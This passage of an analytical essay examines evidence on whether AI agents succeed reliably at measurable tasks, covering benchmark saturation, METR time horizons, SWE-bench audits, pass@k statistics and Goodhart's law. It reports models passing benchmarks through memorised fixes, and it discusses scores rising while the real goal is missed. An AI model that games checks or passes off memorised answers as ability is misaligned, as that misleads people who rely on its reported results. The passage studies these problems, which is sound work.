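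Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number with 270 digits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Lu had used Cognition's Devin agent and Weis had used Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the calculations ran on idle machines. The AI systems thus did engineering work on a known method, while people supplied the goal and a great deal of hardware. A bug in the agents' code could have wasted the computing time, but it could not have produced a wrong answer that passed the check. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

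### Rewriting large programs

Most software has no check as conclusive as multiplication. A rewrite comes closer than most programming jobs because the old program shows what the new one should do, and its tests can often be reused. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The engineer could not closely read nearly 49,000 lines a day, and so had to rely heavily on automatic checks.

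GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, also has AI systems rebuild existing programs. The benchmark's makers can create an almost unlimited number of tests by running the original and the rebuilt program on the same input and comparing the outputs. Like any software tests, these cover only the inputs that somebody tries, so they are weaker than a proof.

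### Proteins and car parts

Some results can only be checked in the physical world. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports using its general-purpose models to design proteins that bind to particular target molecules. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). A laboratory has to make each protein before testing it, so an AI system can't check millions of designs this way, as it could with a fast computer program. Binding is only an early step towards a useful medicine.

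In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept. It is easy to check whether a part is in the right box, but every attempt takes time on a real machine, and a failure may damage the part or hold up the line.

An 11% success rate may be more useful to a laboratory than a 96% success rate is to a factory. If 11 out of 100 designs bind, the laboratory can keep those and throw away the rest. A robot that handles 1,000 parts a day at 96% leaves 40 failures, and somebody has to deal with each one.

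### How many attempts failed?

Most announcements of mathematical results don't include success rates, unlike the protein and robot results. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company put the cost of each at under $2,000 but did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. With nine such failures for every success, the cost per solution would have been up to $20,000.

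International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that for its next large release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, which came to 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough indication of the success rate because one group may answer several problems, some results are only partial progress, and OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it found uninteresting. Some of the proofs that nobody had yet checked in Lean may also be wrong.

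The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model used about 32 hours for every group of results it produced. Harder problems can take far more computing. OpenAI used about a century of agent time (about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, as The Next Web reports) for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

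Even with an accurate success rate over 4,000 problems, a mathematician could not judge how likely the model is to solve a particular problem of hers without knowing how OpenAI chose the 4,000 and how much they resemble hers. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has recommended that companies publish information on how they select tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

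Claimed successes need checking too, and a proof checker can't establish whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Landymore explains in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that the website listed the problems as open only because its owner, Thomas Bloom, didn't know of a solution. AI systems have since solved many problems that really were open, but the mistake shows how easily their successes can be overcounted.

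A list of achievements can also hide what people originally asked for. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude failed, but after some encouragement it raised the known lower limit on the share of those points that obey the hypothesis. This advance belongs on any such list, but anyone who needed a proof that August would not have had one. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November.

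Repeated attempts on the same problem would be better evidence of what a user can expect. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a study in which GPT-5.5 Pro independently reproduced an earlier AI disproof of one of Erdős's conjectures "in eight attempts", which could mean that it succeeded once in eight tries or every time. Someone who only wants the proof may not mind which, because she can keep trying until Lean accepts one and loses only time and money on the failures. But the difference matters a lot if she has a deadline or can't afford eight attempts.

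## How much do rising benchmark scores prove?

A benchmark avoids the main weakness of a list of achievements, because its makers choose the tasks in advance and count the failures too. Benchmarks also provide the simplest argument for trusting AI with measurable tasks. Researchers publish a set of tasks that experts call hard and AI systems mostly fail, and a few years later, or lately a few months later, the best systems solve nearly all of them. Since this keeps happening, AI systems will probably master the next task with a clear score as well.

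Accounts of rising benchmark scores usually start with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers held a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses at the main object in each picture. The 2012 winner was wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the winner was wrong less than 4% of the time, while a trained person who had tried the task was wrong about 5% of the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension, although they were still useless for most tasks.

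AI models now reach high scores on new tests much faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores from September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Astra also scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of advanced maths problems. It still had room to improve on other tests, such as AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4%. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, new versions had already replaced some of the September tests. The launch benchmarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* include version 2.1 of BenchCAD, a test on which the September model had scored 95.9%.

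Benchmark scores have risen impressively, but benchmark tasks are not a random sample of measurable tasks. A test on which every system scores zero can't be used to compare systems, so hardly anyone would build a benchmark that involves factoring thousand-digit numbers. Makers also tend to leave out tasks that current models can already do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered its questions against the best language models of the time. Early scores on such a test are low partly because of the filter, which makes the later rise look steeper. The record therefore supports a prediction about tasks somewhat beyond current models, but it is much weaker evidence about measurable tasks in general.

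### Measuring tasks in human time

Scores on different tests can't be combined into a trend, because 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one are not on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, therefore measured tasks by how long they take people. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longer ones is an eight-hour job speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times.

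The researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results. For a task that takes a person time $t$, they modelled the agent's chance of success as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2, the formula gives a 35% chance of success on a ten-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is about typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

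The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

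GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those years the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. When METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks, it found a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, while a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. A forecast therefore depends heavily on which years of data the forecaster uses.

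The method was supposed to outlast other benchmarks, but like them it only works while there are tasks that the agent fails. METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in its *Progress Report* (2026) it called the suite "nearly saturated".

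In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needed judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

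### How solid is the trend?

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, but METR's original data included only 14 tasks of that length. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which AI companies train for anyway. The fitted curve put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. It solved none of the six that take two to four hours.

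A METR employee replied that other curves produce the same exponential trend, and a later reanalysis supports the reply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The claim that horizons have doubled is therefore safer than the claim that a particular agent has a 12-hour horizon.

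A doubling of an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

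The choice of scale also affects how dramatic the progress looks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had raw scores of 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks, while their horizons roughly tripled. Both descriptions are correct, and the horizon has a meaningful unit, but a tripled horizon doesn't mean an agent is three times as good.

### SWE-bench, twice repaired and twice abandoned

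SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and became the standard test of AI programming. Each task starts from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests that the developers wrote to go with theirs. Some check the new behaviour, and others check that everything else still works.

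These tests were written for a different purpose, and many were unfair to anyone who hadn't seen the developers' solution. One required a warning in the exact wording the developers chose in a later discussion. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, three to a task. They rejected 68.3%, and OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% on the new set, without any change to the model. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

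By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the slow progress, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of those were impossible, no agent working only from the description could score more than about 84%, which is only about three points above the best score.

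An agent could still benefit from memorized fixes, though, because the projects and their fixes are public and end up in the text on which companies train their models. OpenAI had warned about this problem, called contamination, when it launched Verified. In the 2026 audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model referred to a later version of the software that had such a parameter. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only a task's identification number, the model reproduced the developers' fix line for line. All the models OpenAI tested had been trained on at least some of the tasks.

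Unfair tests and contamination make each other worse. An agent that has memorized the developers' fix passes an unfair test that rejects good solutions from agents that have never seen the task. As scores neared the maximum, further gains depended increasingly on memorization. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks and showed less contamination.

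On the 731 public tasks of Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them under human supervision, and a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers on each, and counted 249 as broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

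### What each flaw does to a score

The auditors found four main kinds of flaw, and they don't all push the score in the same direction.

Overly strict tests make the score too low because they require details that are not in the task description. In one task from Verified, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent fails if it solves the problem with a function of another name.

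Underspecified prompts have a similar effect, but here the tests require whole features that the description leaves out. In another Verified task, the developers had fixed three problems at once, but the description mentions only one. An agent that does exactly what the description asks fails because the tests check for all three fixes.

Low-coverage tests, by contrast, make scores too high, because they check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete fixes pass. The two reviews disagreed most about this flaw. The engineers found it in 9.4% of the tasks in Pro, and the AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1%. False passes are probably harder to notice than false failures, because people usually don't investigate a task that passed.

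Misleading prompts point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. They also lower scores, especially for agents that follow instructions closely. A benchmark with many such prompts could rank a careful agent below one that guesses what the tests accept.

The best agent scored 80.3% on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks are broken. If it had failed every broken task, it could have scored 70% at most, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Low-coverage tests explain some of those passes. Others may come from good guesses at the missing requirements or from memorized solutions, since OpenAI had found some contamination in Pro too.

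The flaws can't explain the whole rise, however. Even if the models went from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would add only 30 points, and the score rose by 57. On the sound tasks, the success rate must have risen from at most 33% to at least 72%, though contamination could have inflated the second figure. OpenAI was right to stop recommending the benchmark, but models probably had become much better at this sort of programming, as its scores suggested.

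### Rankings and levels

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks, argues that models' rankings hold up much better on new data than their absolute scores do. In the classic example, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but those that had done better on the old pictures generally did better on the new ones too.

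Something similar happened with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI suspected that models had already seen the flaws in it, so it built another version from flaws found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the old version and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The new tasks may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But Astra led on both versions, and its lead was larger on the tasks that neither model could have remembered, which is hard to explain if rising scores are mostly memory.

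A model's ranking can change if it has seen more of a test than another model has, and rankings can also differ between tests. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's top tier, 97.6% to 87.8%, but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam, 57.2% to 65.0%.

More importantly, a ranking isn't enough for somebody who wants to delegate. The wholesaler with the slow ordering program could use one to choose an agent, but to decide whether she can install its work without checking it, she needs to know how often it gets such a job right. Benchmarks are good evidence that AI systems are improving but poor evidence of how often they succeed, so they support the weaker claim about delegation more than the strong one.

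### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Even a benchmark with fair tests and no contamination can have weak construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the quality people take it to measure. For example, SWE-bench scores are supposed to show skill at software engineering, but METR found that project maintainers would not accept many of the fixes that pass the benchmark's tests.

Doubts about rising benchmark scores usually concern the choice of tasks. Popular benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The agents don't have to deal with anyone else, few tasks limit their resources, and few include penalties for mistakes. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR has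 raised a milder concern of the same kind about Anthropic's internal index of model ability, which began to rise 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

This objection has less force against the claim that AI can handle measurable tasks than against predictions about whole jobs. Showing that AI struggles with office politics, for example, would not refute the claim about measurable tasks. But plenty of work with a clear number is also messy. Anyone can measure the running time of the wholesaler's program, but an accountant also depends on its log.

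Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness on 16 factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both. The sample didn't include the messiest jobs in offices and factories, so progress on those could still be slower.

Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, which are a better test than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares these figures with estimates, extrapolated from benchmarks, of how long a task AI can handle. After he adjusted for faulty tools and impossible requests, AI could handle research tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

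Part of that gap comes from differences in whose work was timed. When METR tested agents on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success matched what you would expect from the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the work well, this could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. That would still be a large error for anyone planning a project, and a manager who reads "12 hours" will naturally take it to mean 12 hours of her own staff's time.

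The same internal figures are also evidence that AI progress extends beyond benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers needed these tasks done. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

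## How consistently do AI systems succeed?

The 46% success rate that OpenAI reports for research tasks of two to four hours could come from either of two very different agents. One always completes the same 46% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 46% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A manager can learn which tasks the first agent completes and stop checking its work on those, but she would always have to check the second agent's work.

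Researchers separate these cases by running an agent several times on each task and reporting two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

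$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k,$$

and a benchmark reports the average over its tasks. Take two agents that both average 50%, and run each task eight times. An agent that always solves the same half has a pass@8 and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with an even chance on everything has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

Evaluators don't know $p$ in advance, so they run the agent several times and count its successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k, which is the share of all groups of $k$ recorded attempts that contain at least one success. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts. Those attempts form 28 pairs, of which 13 contain at least one success and only one contains two. Pass@2 is therefore about 46% and pass^2 is under 4%. Readers can't do this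 calculation for many papers, because they report only the average success rate, often from a single run of each task, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out.

### How far apart the two figures fall

Accounting is a good test of consistency because a company has to close its books every month. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks set in ten simulated companies. Accountants wrote the tasks, which have an average of 13.7 grading criteria each. Every model tried each task eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt.

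Meeting all of a task's criteria was much rarer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had the best pass@8, at 21.5%, or about 34 of the 160 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best pass^8, at 2.6%, or about 4 tasks. Muse Spark's pass^8 can't have been higher than that, so it must have failed at least once on at least 88% of the tasks it solved. On 58% of the tasks, no model met all the criteria in any run.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the AI judge that grades the work, which agrees with expert graders 97% of the time. If that figure applies to each criterion and the errors are random, a flawless answer would get full marks only about 66% of the time, and a flawless agent's pass^8 would be about 4%. If the judge made the same errors on every run, the flawless agent's pass^8 would be about 66%. The real figure is probably between the two, so the 2.6% partly reflects the judge's errors.

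AI systems do much better on other tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The questions require figures, such as California's Medicaid spending on medical transport, from real spreadsheets and reports. If all the questions were equally hard, Astra would need about a 91% chance of answering correctly on each attempt to reach that score. Astra is newer than the models in the accounting test and had to succeed five times instead of eight, so the kind of task explains only part of the difference.

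On τ³-Banking, an agent in *Beneath the Surface* (2026) averaged 27.4% over eight runs but solved 54.6% of the tasks at least once, a measure called pass@8. Improving one of these figures doesn't always improve the other. The paper compares sixteen agents before and after automatic changes to their design. Average success rose in eleven cases and pass@8 in ten, and in four cases the two moved in opposite directions.

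### Time horizons at a higher standard

GPT-5's time horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80% (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). For the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about four hours, while its 50% horizon was around sixteen.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, because those two trends are very similar.

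If METR is right, requiring a higher success rate delays delegation but doesn't rule it out. On METR's type of curve, an agent that completes 50% of tasks that take people five hours and 80% of those that take one hour would complete 90% of tasks that take about 24 minutes and 99% of those that take about 90 seconds. The task length it can handle 99% of the time would have to double nearly eight times to reach five hours, which would take about two years and nine months at one doubling every 131 days. But this estimate extends the curve far beyond the success rates METR reports, and Marcus is right that nobody has shown it holds there.

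### Long tasks, with and without a check

Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. To have a 50% chance, it would need to get each step right 96.6% of the time.

Now add a perfect check after every step and allow up to five tries. The agent fails a step only if all five tries fail, which has a probability of $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The chance of completing all 20 steps is

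$$\left(1 - 0.4^5\right)^{20} \approx 81\%.$$

This takes at most about 33 attempts on average, compared with 20 if the agent tries each step once, and raises the chance of success from about one in 27,000 to four in five. An unreliable agent can therefore be good enough for a checkable task, but the check has to come early. If a perfect check is possible only at the end, the agent needs about 27,000 complete runs on average to produce one that passes.

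Retries help only with steps that the agent sometimes gets right. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves consistently, inconsistently and never. If the agent never solves one of the 20 steps, the whole task fails however many tries it gets. The relevant figure for each step is therefore its pass@5, which can be far below the 99% that the formula gives for an average success rate of 60%.

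Success at each step also depends on the steps before it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that average accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recover after a mistake. Multiplying a constant success rate therefore overestimates how often an agent working without checks will succeed. Catching a mistake early may fix that step and make later errors less likely.

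How much a model gains from repeated attempts can depend on whether it learns if each answer is correct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute in which six models could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half of the runs, the models learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they learned only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

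Even the smaller gains look better than they would in practice, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. A user with no way to check the answers wouldn't know which one to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On a set of medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

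### When the check makes mistakes

Real checks sometimes pass wrong answers. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, and let $f$ be the share of wrong attempts that the check passes. If the check passes every right attempt, the share of accepted results that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

When an agent succeeds less often, a smaller share of the results that pass a check are right, even if the check is just as accurate. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If an agent is right 30% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones, of which 14 pass, so about 96% of the accepted results are right. On a much harder task, where the agent is right 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones, of which about 20 pass, so about 34% of the accepted results are right.

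More attempts don't raise the share of accepted results that are right, since they add right and wrong results in the same proportion. For 95% of accepted results to be right on the harder task, the check could pass only about one in 1,900 wrong attempts. A proof checker such as Lean can meet that standard if the theorem is stated correctly, but ordinary software tests probably can't. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of SWE-bench in which 7.8% of patches were counted as correct although they failed the developers' own test suite. An accepted answer to a very hard problem therefore deserves more suspicion than an accepted answer to an easy one, unless the check almost never errs.

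Small errors in a check also add up over a long task. In the 20-step example, a check that passes 2% of wrong attempts lets the agent finish about 83% of the time, slightly more often than a perfect check does. But nearly a quarter of those tasks contain at least one wrong step, so the agent gets every step right about 64% of the time.

### Repairs that have to last

Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena to test agents on broken live software, where a failed attempt can do damage. Each of its 20 tasks runs an application, such as an online shop or a workplace chat service, under simulated traffic and with one or more planted faults. The agent has an hour to find and repair them. A hidden verifier measures speed and errors under fresh traffic, and restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. It also checks whether the agent kept the data intact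 and stayed within its permissions. The researchers made sure that each task's reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

One study ran ten models three times at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in all. The best combination of model and effort had a pass rate of 64.3%. The models' average pass rates across effort levels ranged from 26% to 59%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest.

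Most agents quickly found the right place to start, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the runs with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the 672 that failed, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing or duplicate records remained. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent changed a setting again after correcting it.

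More reasoning did little to prevent this. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost rose 2.3-fold. Given the uncertainty, the true gain could be zero. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that kept making changes, but some of those may have continued because they could see that something was still wrong.

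An average attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28, so retrying would be cheap if failed attempts did no harm. But if a repair corrupts a shop's orders, the shop can't try again unless it has a copy to restore. Incident-Arena has no human comparison, but Fu and colleagues cite a similar database benchmark on which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Small differences between the models mean little, because each setting had only three trials and 13 of the 20 tasks were in the same chat application.

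### Is consistency improving as fast as average scores?

The most direct evidence suggests that AI systems do not succeed consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose a lot over those releases, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the models' own confidence rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on the customer-service tasks and barely any on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and rewording an instruction could still change the outcome.

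The researchers' definition of consistency partly explains the result. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs on a task, its consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that goes from no successes in five runs to three has clearly improved, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. A manager would be more interested in pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, which never falls when the agent's chance of success rises. Faulty grading doesn't explain the result, because excluding 24 customer-service tasks with known errors hadn't reliably improved consistency.

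McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more consistent than older ones on five of six benchmarks, counting only tasks that a model had solved in at least two runs. The models in that study could submit many answers per run, often with feedback, whereas Rabanser and colleagues scored a single result. Consistency therefore seems to be clearly improving when a model can try again, but improving more slowly when its first result has to be right.

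Pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, would lag behind average scores even if agents improved steadily. If every task were equally hard, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% would raise pass^8 only from 0.4% to 17%, and a further rise to 95% would bring it to 66%. Even with a 95% success rate, an accountant who handed over one job a month without checking it would get a wrong result about once every 20 months.

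## Why can a score rise while the real goal is missed?

In all these consistency figures, an attempt counts as a success when its score is high enough. But most scores are proxies for what the owner wants, so an agent can raise its score every time and still fail to deliver it. Economists and social scientists described this problem long before anyone gave a metric to an AI system.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law, possibly before Goodhart: the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it is meant to monitor. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Many writers credit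 it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 article on audits of British universities, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

Taken literally, the popular version is too strong. Running time doesn't become useless to the wholesaler the moment she asks an agent to reduce it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

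1. Regressional: a high score is partly error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, to take an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets very tall players but not the best ones.
2. Extremal: the link holds in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. Longer answers may be more helpful up to a page and less helpful after that.
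3. Causal: somebody changes the number without changing what normally produces it. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
4. Adversarial: somebody with other goals reacts to the metric. When British officials in India offered money for dead cobras, people supposedly bred cobras.

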